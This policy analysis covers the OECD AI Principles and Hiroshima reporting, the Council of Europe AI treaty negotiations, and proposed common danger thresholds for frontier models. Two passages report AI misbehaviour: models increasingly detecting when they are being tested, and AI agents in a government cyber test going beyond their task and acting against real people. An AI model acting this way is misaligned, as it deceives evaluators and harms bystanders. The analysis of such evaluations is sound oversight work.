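The OECD's 2019 AI Principles call for AI that benefits people, respects human rights, is transparent and safe, and has someone accountable for it. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) reports that all 38 OECD members, ten other countries and the EU have adopted them. The G20, which includes China, endorsed principles drawn from them. Governments gave up little by agreeing, because the Principles are only a recommendation and set no thresholds for terms such as "safe".

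The OECD's definition of an AI system has had more legal effect. The November 2023 revision defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. The EU's AI Act uses a close variant, and the Council of Europe's treaty copies it almost word for word.

This lets a company that sells in several countries work out once whether its product counts as AI. But borrowing a definition can change what a law covers. The Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (July 2023) still had its own definition, which included any algorithmic system that uses mathematical techniques and helps people make decisions. A points formula that ranks applicants for public housing would have counted. Under the OECD's wording it probably doesn't, because officials wrote the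 formula and the software infers nothing.

### What companies report under the Hiroshima code

In October 2023 the G7 published a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The code lists eleven actions and came out of the Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan had started that year. In 2024 the G7 asked the OECD to find ways of monitoring whether companies followed the code, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024).

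The OECD launched the resulting questionnaire in February 2025. *Inside AI risk management* (Rendtorff-Smith, Choi and Russo, 2026) lists the questionnaire's seven themes. The explanations here are simplified.

1. Risk identification and evaluation: how the company finds out what its models might do wrong.
2. Risk management and information security: what it does about those risks, and how it protects its models from theft.
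3. Transparency reporting: what it publishes about its models.
4. Organisational governance and incident management: who is responsible, and what happens after a failure.
5. Content authentication and provenance: whether people can tell that AI made a text or image.
6. Research and investment: what work on safety it supports.
7. Human and global interests: what it does for wider goals such as health or education.

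The OECD publishes companies' answers to its reporting framework. Thirteen companies had promised to take part by the time it launched, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code*. Six were American, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and seven were Japanese. Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers were not among them. The OECD published 25 reports in 2025.

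*How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, 2025) analysed these reports for the OECD. The OECD concluded in its announcement that many organisations were developing increasingly sophisticated ways to evaluate risk (Zawya, *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers*, 2025). Larger technology firms had more advanced practices, and few other organisations used tools such as watermarks to mark AI-generated content.

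These findings are based on what companies say they do. Companies with poor practices can also decline to report, so the 25 reports probably make the industry look better than it is.

The questionnaire sets a minimum for disclosure but not for safety. Suppose two developers each discover in testing that their model gives useful advice on making a weapon. One cancels the release. The other adds a filter, tests it for an afternoon and releases the model. If both accurately report what they did, both have taken part fully. The only penalty for the second company is that readers may well think worse of it.

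### What version 2.0 changed

The OECD launched a new version of its reporting framework on 28 May 2026. OECD (2026) calls it the only global framework for companies to report on their efforts to make AI safe and trustworthy, and says it was streamlined to attract smaller firms in particular. The new version also takes account of AI agents and is open to companies that deploy or supply advanced AI as well as those that develop it. Several questions now combine tick boxes with written answers, so readers can count how many companies report a practice and see what each one means by it.

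Combining tick boxes with written answers is useful because readers can easily count how many companies report a practice and also see what each company means by it. If 28 of 31 companies ticked a box for testing by outsiders, that high number could cover both a two-month study with full access to the model and a weekend contest.

Between June and September 2026, 31 organisations submitted reports, more than in the whole of 2025. The growth is real, but the OECD had widened the group it invited, so the figure doesn't show that more leading developers are reporting. The OECD's page on the *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* gave 1 September 2026 as the cut-off for the next review. By late November, Rendtorff-Smith and colleagues were giving 15 January 2027 as the date for the OECD's next analytical report.

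The G7 asked for a way to monitor voluntary action, and the OECD built the reporting framework to do that. Calling the framework diluted would be misleading, because there was no stricter version. The 2026 simplification does seem to trade some depth for more participants, but the public would learn little about other organizations from a questionnaire that only Google and OpenAI had the resources to complete.

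### From the first draft of the treaty to the last

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is a treaty covering AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It began with a feasibility study in 2020, and a new committee started negotiating it in 2022. The governments of the 46 member countries could vote. The European Commission negotiated for the EU, and eleven non-member countries, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel, took part without votes (ANSA's *Council of Europe adopts first AI treaty* (2024)).

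The Council of Europe's *Zero Draft*, which the committee's chair wrote in June 2022, would have covered public bodies and private companies in the same way. It would also have prohibited some practices, including certain kinds of social scoring, where an authority rates people's behaviour and uses the rating to decide whether they can get essential services. The American delegation opposed publishing the draft, according to a Euractiv report cited in CAIDP's *The CoE Convention on AI*. CAIDP, a campaign group, also complains that non-member states could attend the drafting sessions while civil society could not.

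The committee's two drafts from 2023 and the final text show what happened to the main provisions.

| Provision | June 2022 | 2023 | Final text, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private companies | Same rules as public bodies | One rule for all in July, three rival options in December | Each country chooses how to cover them |
| Security and defence | Only defence is outside the treaty | Four options on national security in December, and an exclusion for defence | Defence is outside, and countries need not apply the treaty to national security |
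| Bans | A list of prohibited practices | Countries must set up mechanisms for a moratorium or ban | Countries must assess whether a moratorium or ban is needed |
| Safety | Countries must ensure adequate safety and robustness requirements | The same duty in July, with much of it in brackets by December | Countries take measures, "as appropriate", to promote reliability |
| Whistleblowers | No article | A bracketed article in December | No article |

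Most, but not all, of the changes weaken the text. The July 2023 draft allowed exceptions to the principles on grounds as broad as public safety and important economic interests, if a country's law already permitted them. The final text omits these grounds. The clause on testing before first use was also extended to systems that a developer has significantly modified. The 2022 draft was only the chair's proposal, which no government had agreed to, so comparing it with the final text exaggerates how much anyone gave up.

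### Whether to bind private companies

The American negotiators wanted the treaty to cover only governments' use of AI. Hoxtell, who interviewed people involved in the talks, attributes this to the fact that Congress had passed no general law on AI, so the Biden administration could offer only what existing law allowed and didn't want a treaty to get ahead of domestic policy. It still wanted one, partly to set democracies apart from China in how governments use AI.

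The United States proposed to exempt companies from the treaty by default and let each country decide whether to include them. The European Commission opposed this (Digital Watch's *EU challenges US-led bid to exclude private sector*). Much of the dispute was about this default, under which a country that did nothing would have had no duties concerning companies.

The December 2023 draft (Council of Europe, 2023) set out three options for the treaty's scope. Option A covered everyone. Option B applied the treaty to public bodies and had countries take "appropriate steps" on companies. Option C covered everyone in principle, but countries only had to deal with the risks from companies "progressively".

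The talks stalled in January 2024. According to Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024), the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the UK threatened not to sign if the treaty applied to companies. Of the five, only the UK had a vote. Unlike at a body where one refusal defeats a draft, the other members could have adopted a stricter text over these objections. The five still had influence because the Europeans wanted their signatures.

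The Europeans also had little to lose by giving way. Hoxtell reports that Germany, France, Spain and several other EU countries, as well as the Commission, thought broad participation mattered more than an ambitious text. They would soon have the AI Act, which would bind companies in the EU whatever the treaty required. A strict country loses little by agreeing to a low floor if it keeps its own law. People in countries without such a law had more to lose and less say in the bargain, which, according to CADE's *Landmark agreement reached on Council of Europe’s AI treaty*, the Commission and the American delegation mostly worked out between themselves.

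Article 3 of the final text (Council of Europe, 2024) contains the compromise. A country must apply the treaty to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For all other companies, it must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's purpose. It can either apply the treaty's principles and obligations to those companies or take "other appropriate measures", and it must declare which it has chosen.

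Suppose a welfare office and a bank use the same software to refuse applications. The treaty covers the welfare office in every country that joins. If the software can significantly affect human rights, the applicant must get enough information to contest the refusal and be able to complain to an authority. Norway has declared that it will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to companies, so the bank's customers would get the same protections. Ukraine has declared that it will take other appropriate measures. It could, for instance, rely on its banking law, which might give customers less protection.

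*Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, an April 2024 committee report of the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, called the different treatment of companies "a significant loophole". Its rapporteur, Thórhildur Sunna Ævarsdóttir, wrote that the drafting group had settled some of the compromises on scope at the very end, leaving the full committee no time for a meaningful debate. The report proposed eleven amendments, on subjects including whistleblowers and human review of decisions, but none of them appears in the treaty that ministers adopted on 17 May.

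Critics have also objected that the treaty is unclear. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) argues that unclear coverage of companies makes the law less predictable and puts the treaty's aim at risk. The Global Governance Institute's *The Council of Europe's draft AI Treaty* says the arrangement lets states "pick and choose". That is a little harsh on the final wording, since a country that did nothing about companies would break the treaty. But a country could do little and still argue that its measures were appropriate.

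### National security and unfinished models

A country need not apply the treaty to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests". Three of the four options in the December 2023 draft limited the exemption to "essential" interests, and one of those also required the activities to be necessary. The final text includes neither limit. The Parliamentary Assembly's committee tried to restore the necessity requirement but failed.

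The exemption depends on what the AI is used for, so a company that analyses intercepted messages for an intelligence service is exempt along with the service. The activity must still respect international law, including human rights law. CINGO's *Limitations Related To National Security In CoE Framework Convention on AI* (2023), a position paper by the body that represents non-governmental organisations at the Council of Europe, stressed that the European Convention on Human Rights is the cornerstone of the system. That convention still binds the intelligence services of all 46 member states. In Europe, the exemption therefore removes only the extra AI duties, such as assessing and documenting a system's risks before using it. Outside Europe, Uruguay is subject to the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, but no such court has jurisdiction over the United States, Canada, Japan or Israel.

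This exemption is harder to attribute to the United States. The AI Act also excludes systems used exclusively for national security, and the EU treaties make national security the responsibility of each member state, according to an EU decision on the Council of Europe treaty reproduced by EU Monitor. The Europeans would probably have wanted an exemption even if the United States had not taken part in the negotiations, although perhaps a narrower one.

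A more important exclusion for frontier AI covers research and development on systems that aren't yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A developer can therefore train a very dangerous model without the treaty applying, at least until it tests the model in a way that could affect people. The treaty is also less relevant here because its drafters were thinking of welfare decisions, policing and elections. A country that wanted to use it against a model that helps with biological weapons would have to base its case on the right to life.

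### Many signatures and one ratification

The treaty opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories after Albania joined in June 2026, and the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* still listed 21 on 23 October. Fifteen are Council of Europe members outside the EU. The other six are the EU itself, Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay.

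A country must ratify the treaty, not just sign it, to be bound by its duties. By 23 October only the EU had ratified, on 15 May 2026. The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them by member countries of the Council of Europe. The EU isn't a member, so at least three of the remaining four must come from countries such as Norway, Switzerland or the UK. The treaty enters into force on the first day of the month after three months have passed since the last required ratification. If that ratification came in December 2026, the treaty would enter into force on 1 April 2027.

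The compromise persuaded all five countries that had threatened to stay out of the treaty to sign it. The United States, the UK and Israel signed on the first day. None of the five has ratified it, and the American government is unlikely to do so soon because it has since rejected global governance of AI. The negotiators weakened the rules on companies largely to keep the United States in, and so far they have gained little by it. Six of the eleven countries from outside the Council of Europe that helped negotiate the treaty haven't signed it.

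The loose text plausibly also made signing easier for smaller countries that have no AI law, such as Moldova and Uruguay. But the countries that most needed persuading were the ones with large AI companies, and the concession they asked for was about those companies.

### Whether weak rules tighten later

Supporters of a weak agreement often reply that governments can strengthen it once everyone has joined. The Parliamentary Assembly's committee complained about the loophole but hoped for this, expecting reporting, peer pressure and a "dynamic interpretation" by the treaty's members to bring "advances over time".

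When governments revised the OECD AI Principles in 2024, they added that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down an AI system that risks causing undue harm. The OECD's reporting questionnaire now covers agents, and its answers are easier to compare. These changes are not binding, which is probably why they were easy to agree on. Comparable answers could still help a government that wanted to turn a common practice into law, since it could see how many companies already followed the practice.

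The treaty's requirements haven't tightened, and the process for tightening them can't start until the treaty is in force. Within two years of joining, each country must report on what it has done. The treaty enters into force in April 2027, so the first reports could arrive as late as April 2029, and peer pressure would come after that.

Formal amendment is harder still. The Council of Europe's ministers must approve a change, and then every party to the treaty must accept it. Each new party, including any that joined because the treaty's terms were weak, therefore makes the text harder to strengthen. If each party independently had a 95% chance of accepting an amendment, five parties would all accept it about 77% of the time, and 21 parties about 34% of the time. These figures are only illustrative, because real governments influence one another.

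The Council of Europe has a better way around this, which is to add protocols that bind only the countries that ratify them. Its 1950 human rights convention allowed the death penalty. A 1983 protocol abolished it in peacetime, and a 2002 protocol abolished it in all circumstances. Willing countries went ahead, and others joined later. The AI treaty's preamble anticipates further instruments of this kind, and a protocol on private companies would be an obvious one. The precedent is encouraging, but progress was slow, since the 1983 protocol came 33 years after the convention.

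The closest thing to such an addition so far is HUDERIA, a method for assessing an AI system's effects on human rights, which the negotiating committee adopted in November 2024. HUDERIA is voluntary guidance, whereas the 2022 draft would have required countries to use a common method with objective criteria for significant risk. The negotiating committee has since ended its work, and a new Council of Europe committee on digital technologies has taken over.

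When the EU ratified the treaty in May 2026, it declared that it would apply the treaty to companies through the AI Act. Two months later, lawmakers postponed the Act's rules on hiring, policing and similar uses, which the treaty's drafters had most in mind, until December 2027.

Countries can adopt stricter rules for companies without an amendment or a protocol. Under Article 3, any country can change its declaration at any time by writing to the Council of Europe's Secretary General, so Ukraine could adopt Norway's position, or the reverse.

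## A common threshold for dangerous capabilities

Neither the OECD's questionnaire nor the Council of Europe's treaty specifies when an AI model becomes too dangerous to release. Most existing thresholds for frontier AI come from the companies that build the models. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to set the thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless the company reduced them enough.

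The Seoul text sets no thresholds. A company that accepts a one in 1,000 yearly chance of a catastrophe and one that accepts only one in a million both keep the promise, as long as each writes down its limit. Outsiders therefore have trouble comparing the policies that followed. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve of these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Nine have capability thresholds, and eight set conditions for halting a model's development.

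### Three companies' wording

The latest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect in July 2026. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* dates from April 2026, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* from April 2025. Their thresholds for four dangers, in simplified wording, are as follows.

| Danger | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | None | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | High: automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the search for useful flaws. Critical: does this against hardened targets without human help |
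| Known biological or chemical weapons | Significant help for people with basic technical training | Help for people with low to medium resources that adds expected harm on a severe scale | High: meaningful help for novices |
| New biological or chemical weapons | Replaces the rare specialist whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit | No separate threshold | Critical: lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does all the engineering itself |
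| Automated AI research | Replaces all the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or doubles the pace of AI progress | Speeds up AI progress substantially; a higher level covers fully automating a team's work | Critical: delivers a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* separates High capabilities, which could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, from Critical ones, which could create new ways. A model that reaches the High level needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches the Critical level also needs them during development.

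Google DeepMind's thresholds mostly depend on expected harm, and OpenAI's on what the model can do. Suppose a model can automate whole attacks, but defenders gain from it as much as attackers. OpenAI would have to call it High, but Google DeepMind could reasonably decide that it adds no expected harm.

The companies also use different baselines to measure how much a model helps. Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI. OpenAI's threshold for known weapons uses the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for new weapons suggests using the best AI models of 2023. A model that helps a team exactly as much as the best 2023 model did adds nothing by Anthropic's baseline but may add quite a lot by Google DeepMind's.

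In an earlier version of its policy, Anthropic listed cyberattacks among the capabilities that might need stronger safeguards and promised to set thresholds for these capabilities in a future version. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reproduces the passage. Anthropic dropped cyberattacks from the list when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the July version still has no threshold for them.

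Anthropic also changed its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. The old one covered models that gave expert-backed teams "significant help". In April 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that many models already met this threshold if it was read literally, and in May it adopted the wording about replacing a rare specialist. The new wording is clearer and probably closer to the real danger. But a company that can rewrite a threshold after its models have reached it isn't bound by it the way a carmaker is bound by a braking test, which is a good reason to want a shared floor.

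Google DeepMind moved in the other direction in April by adding a lower level for weapons that could cause significant but not severe harm. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, supported the addition but found that the framework still relies on the company's own judgement, with limited outside accountability.

### The triggers in law

Laws have mostly used compute thresholds, and the EU AI Act sets one at 10^25 operations. A 2023 US executive order set a reporting threshold of 10^26, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, also applies above 10^26. A developer that trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations therefore has extra duties in Europe but none under the Californian law.

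The computing power used to train a model has become a poorer guide to how dangerous it is. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, found that capability gains increasingly come after a model's initial training. One method is to let the model use more computing power each time it answers, which doesn't add to the training total.

Compute only determines who has duties. SB 53 also defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. But the developer decides which capabilities would create such a risk, and California can penalise the developer only for failing to follow the developer's own framework. Anthropic handles SB 53 in a separate document, and its main policy uses "catastrophic risk" in a plain, broader sense, without a numerical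 threshold.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, works in a similar way. Signatories must assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI. For each risk, the company defines its own measurable levels, including at least one that its model hasn't reached. OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework in May to explain how its practices fit both the code and the Californian law.

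*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that company frameworks served as a foundation for these laws. Legislators made a voluntary practice mandatory but mostly left the thresholds where the companies had set them.

### What a common floor would add

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes turning the companies' wording into shared minimums. The researchers, from Brown University and CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, published it on 20 July. Their common floor combines a minimum trigger for every company with a shared procedure for measuring whether a model has reached it.

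The shared procedure is the more important part. Without it, two companies with the same capability threshold could design their own tests and apply the threshold very differently, much as they can choose their own risk criteria under ISO/IEC 42001. Under this proposal, an auditor could run the same test on both companies' models. Anterola and colleagues accept that no existing body could make the companies comply.

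The approach gave a usable trigger for cyberattacks, none for biological weapons, and a rather lenient one for automated AI research.

### A formula for expected harm

For cyberattacks and weapons, the proposal starts from expected harm. For each route by which an attacker could cause damage,

harm per year = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

The analyst calculates this for each route with and without AI and adds up the differences. The analyst then multiplies the total by an adjustment for how the developer releases the model, because an attacker can do more with a model anyone can download than with one only vetted customers can use.

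For example, one estimate starts from the assumption that criminals make 50,000 ransom attacks on large companies a year without AI, that half succeed, and that each success costs $4 million, for a total of $100 billion. It then assumes that AI adds 10% more attempts, or 5,000, and that 60% of these succeed, which adds $12 billion. Across ten routes, a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, released in April, would add $67.9 billion a year in costs if anyone could use it through a public online service.

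The calculation includes only the extra attempts, so it leaves out any benefit from AI to criminals who were already active. If their success rate also rose from 50% to 60%, this one route would add $32 billion instead of $12 billion.

| How the developer releases the model | Adjustment | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can download it | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public online service | 1 | $67.9 billion |
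| Public service with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers only | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| Inside the company only | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

The paper uses the $1 billion threshold in SB 53 for comparison. To stay below it, a developer would have to limit attackers' access to about 1.5% of what a public service allows. Auditors could test this by asking a company that restricts its model to vetted customers how often impostors get through. The answer would matter more than the label "trusted access".

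Anterola and colleagues are open about how weak the inputs are.

- The starting figure for all cybercrime, $500 billion a year, has a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and every result scales with it. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to only $16.6 billion.
- They chose the numbers for the ten routes so that they would add up to $500 billion.
- The release adjustments are their own guesses.
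- The formula ignores what defenders gain from AI. About 73% of the total comes from common, low-skill crime, where they think AI defences are most advanced. If defenders stopped three-quarters of that, the total would fall to $30.7 billion.
- SB 53 counts a single incident, whereas the formula adds up a year of mostly small ones.
- For attacks on large companies, they have two estimates of the chance of success, 60% from tests and 8.4% from multiplying the stages of an attack. They leave the sevenfold gap unexplained.

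The paper draws only one firm conclusion, that public release of such a model goes past $1 billion, because this holds even with the lowest starting figure ($13.6 billion). But by the paper's own numbers, a model that never completes a whole simulated attack would still add about $49.9 billion. Nearly every capable public model would fail the $1 billion test, so it can't show where the threshold should be. The paper sensibly doesn't use the dollar figures to set its trigger for cyberattacks.

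### The lowest trigger for cyberattacks

The trigger instead uses The Last Ones, a test from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) that simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it. Under the proposal, a model needs stronger safeguards if it completes all 32 steps at least once in a preset number of trials.

The testers must also set the model's token limit at 100 million. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. Without a fixed limit, a company could avoid the trigger by stopping its tests early.

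Anterola and colleagues prefer "any completion" to a rate such as 5% because no model finished the test before 2026, so a first completion looks like a real change in ability. This choice also avoids having to defend a particular percentage. They propose, in less detail, higher triggers for models that find unknown software flaws by themselves and for models that break into well-defended networks by themselves.

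Ten trials give only a rough estimate of how often a model succeeds. If a model succeeds in two of them, its true success rate could be well above or below 20%. A model with a true rate of 2.5% would succeed at least twice about one time in 40, and a model with a true rate of 56% would succeed at most twice about as often. These two rates are the approximate limits of the usual 95% confidence interval.

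Requiring the bottom of this interval to be above zero is meant to stop one lucky run from setting off the trigger, but it doesn't, because with this kind of interval the bottom is above zero whenever the model succeeds at least once. One success in ten runs gives an interval of about 0.003 to 0.45, which is enough to set off the trigger.

Missing a dangerous model is the bigger worry. If a model succeeds 5% of the time, ten trials have a 40% chance of producing at least one success, and 50 trials have a 92% chance. A model with no successes in ten trials could still have a true success rate as high as 31%. The paper rightly calls for fixing the number of trials in advance but doesn't propose a number, and ten seems too few.

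A more basic objection is that fixed tests go out of date. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped committing to tests named in advance, because they could miss new risks or prove too cautious, and because its most accurate tests kept changing. It now requires a strong argument about safety instead, which it admits leaves room for companies to disagree about what a good argument is. For a global minimum, a fixed test still seems better because it makes companies comparable, provided that somebody replaces it regularly.

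### Two models in April 2026

Two releases in the same month show what a shared trigger might change. On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which completed AISI's test in three of ten trials. A newer checkpoint of the model completed it in six. On 23 April, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which completed it in two.

OpenAI had a threshold for cyberattacks and judged that GPT-5.5 had reached its High threshold. It added safeguards, opened a trusted-access programme for some users, and published the test results. Anthropic had no such threshold, so its policy did not require a response. Yet Mythos Preview did better in the test and, as Anterola and colleagues read it, also met OpenAI's definition of High. With ten trials each, the intervals for the two models overlap, so their ranking is uncertain. Under the proposed floor, both models would have needed stronger safeguards.

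The comparison makes Anthropic look less careful than it was. It gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, which is much safer than offering a public service, according to the paper's own table. The missing threshold didn't lead to a reckless release, but it left the decision to Anthropic's judgement that month, and outsiders had no written rule to hold the company to.

### Why biology has no usable floor

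Although the companies' thresholds for known biological weapons are fairly similar, Anterola and colleagues couldn't set a common floor because they had no evidence for any of the three quantities in the formula. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that the number of attempts is close to zero. Nobody has observed how often a whole attempt succeeds, and the harm per success is hypothetical. Analysts can use crime surveys to correct their estimates of ransom attacks, but they have no similar way to check expert estimates about biology.

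Even structuring an estimate of an attack's chance of success is hard. The paper divides an attack into six stages and multiplies the chances of passing each one. Some stages mainly require information, which language models are good at providing. Others require laboratory skill or physical access, where models help less. Suppose an attacker has a 40% chance of getting through the planning stage and a one in 10,000 chance of getting through everything after it. The overall chance is 4 in 100,000. If AI raises the first figure to 80%, the overall chance doubles, but only to 8 in 100,000.

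The authors would therefore count only the help a model gives at the practical stages. This is open to question, since they measure AI's effect against a world without it, and a doubling at the planning stage doubles the final risk just as a doubling later on does. They would reply that models are already near the top of the scale on planning, so more planning tests can't distinguish between them. They also expect the practical barriers to weaken as AI design tools and laboratory automation improve.

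Some stages have several possible routes, which makes the calculation harder. If an attacker can pass a stage in two independent ways, each with a 30% chance of success, the chance of passing is 51%. A model that includes only one way understates the risk. According to the paper, experts haven't settled how many real alternatives exist.

Each available test covers only part of the problem. On a test of practical virology knowledge, leading models score about 52% and human experts about 22%, but the test covers only one stage of the process. Anthropic has run trials covering nearly the whole process, in which experts scored plans written with and without a model's help. Plans written with Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those written without a model. For Claude Opus 4.5 the figure was 1.97, just short of the two-fold improvement Anthropic had chosen as a warning sign. Its successor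 was slightly less helpful, but this may not reflect a real decline in capability, because the trials were small, had no published uncertainty intervals, and models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. A 2024 trial by RAND, a research organisation, found no significant difference between groups with and without access to the models of the time.

The proposal specifies a future floor. Experts would estimate how much a model helps at each stage of an attack, and a computer would combine their uncertain estimates in many simulations. The threshold would be crossed if, in at least a tenth of the simulations, the model's help at the practical stages at least doubled the chance of success. Nobody has collected these estimates. The floor would also target pandemic-scale disasters, whereas SB 53 starts at 50 deaths and so would cover much smaller attacks.

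Anthropic has treated its lower biological threshold as crossed since Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, as a precaution. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High without definitive evidence that it was, while Google DeepMind judged in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro was still below its threshold. Until the estimates exist, the most useful common rule for biology might be that a company applies its safeguards unless it can show that the model doesn't need them. Anterola and colleagues don't propose this rule, but Anthropic and OpenAI already do something close to it.

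### Five times faster for three months

Automated AI research has no attackers or victims to count, so the formula doesn't apply. The danger is that AI systems speed up AI development until safety work and the defences against every other risk can't keep up. Anterola and colleagues propose a floor based on that speed, which a model crosses if it speeds up AI progress to at least five times the past trend for at least three months.

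The common threshold comes from comparing Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds. Three months at five times the normal pace produce 15 months' worth of progress, and a year at double the pace produces 24 months' worth. Both are 12 months more than usual.

| Threshold | Pace | Lasting | Progress made | Extra progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2 times normal | 12 months | 24 months' worth | 12 months' worth |
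| OpenAI, if "several months" means three | 5 times normal | 3 months | 15 months' worth | 12 months' worth |

The match depends on reading OpenAI's "several months" as three, since four would give 16 extra months. It also depends on both companies starting from the same normal pace.

Although the extra progress is equal, the thresholds aren't equally strict. Reaching five times the normal pace takes a more capable model, so a developer can go further before crossing OpenAI's threshold. The authors choose it for that reason and call it the "minimum common denominator". Google DeepMind's vaguer phrase about substantial acceleration is compatible with it. The authors choose a level that none of the three companies would need to refuse, although none had a veto.

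That choice means the common floor can miss a large acceleration. A company whose AI progress ran at four times the normal pace for a year would gain 36 extra months of progress, three times as much as either threshold describes. It would cross Anthropic's threshold, if automation caused the acceleration, but not the common floor. A floor for this danger should probably also cover slower accelerations that last longer, for example by counting the accumulated extra progress.

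The authors measure the pace with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They divide the rise in score between two of a company's leading models by the time between them, and compare the result with the company's earlier trend.

The test case is Mythos Preview, which scored 161. Claude Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier, scored 145, so scores rose at a rate of 43.6 points a year. That is 2.7 times the rate between two earlier Claude models, which was 16.4 points a year. Mythos Preview would have needed a score of about 175 to cross the floor. The speedup was still more than the doubling in Anthropic's threshold, but it was measured over four and a half months instead of a year, and the scores don't show whether AI caused it.

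Anterola and colleagues admit that this last gap is serious, since more computing power or more staff could also speed up progress. They suggest checking the inputs to research where data exist, but argue that a sudden acceleration would justify more safeguards whatever its cause, because every other risk would arrive sooner.

The measure also lags, because a new model's score reflects the help that earlier models gave in building it, and its own contribution shows up only in its successors' scores. Companies might postpone a release to lengthen the interval and lower the rate, so the authors would like auditors to see models before release. The result depends on which benchmarks are in the index, so whoever maintains the index would have some influence over when the floor applies.

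Anthropic has also had trouble applying its own threshold. In February, Anthropic (2026) wrote that confidently ruling out that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed an earlier version was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It reworded the threshold again on 8 July, but the proposal, published twelve days later, was based on the April text. Progress must now be twice as fast as both the expected pace and the fastest sustained pace Anthropic has seen without much help from AI. If the expected pace were 16 points a year and the fastest earlier stretch had reached 20, the threshold would move from 32 points to 40. The new wording also excludes cases where AI greatly speeds up research but overall progress stays steady because other factors are slowing it.

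### Where the newest models stand

The lowest cyber trigger already looks outdated. In August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out Critical capability for Astra, a model still in development. It tightened its security and paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet the new requirements. Its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had been classified only as High.

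In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results on Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network. Zero Energy has stronger security than The Last Ones, which represents a small, weakly defended company, and it lacks that network's deliberate route in. Both Astra models, with their safeguards switched off for the test, solved Zero Energy in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. This is close to the highest trigger that Anterola and colleagues described, and models reached this level less than five months after they published.

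Some caution is reasonable because simulated networks are easier to attack than real ones. AISI noted that its earlier tests lacked defenders who respond to an attack. A different kind of test produced less dramatic results. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular set the model goals to reach against current commercial software and hardware. Its success rate was 63% on easy tasks and 30% on medium ones, compared with 14% and 15% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A company that wanted a trigger with some room left above it could start with tasks like the medium ones.

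A common trigger also needs testers who can run the tests safely. In August, AISI reported that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had gone beyond their task and acted against real people. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests and could not resume most of its work until around the end of September, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A floor that relies on a single institute's test would need a second body able to run it.

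The release adjustment has also become harder to apply. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that a Chinese model, which anyone has been able to download since November, matched Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 from June on three new simulated networks. In July AISI had estimated that downloadable models were four to seven months behind the best restricted ones on cyber tasks. A trigger that applies only to restricted models can therefore delay attackers' access to a capability by perhaps half a year, but not much more, because users can remove a downloadable model's safeguards and the developer can't recall it.

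## Proposals in 2026 for who should set a frontier floor

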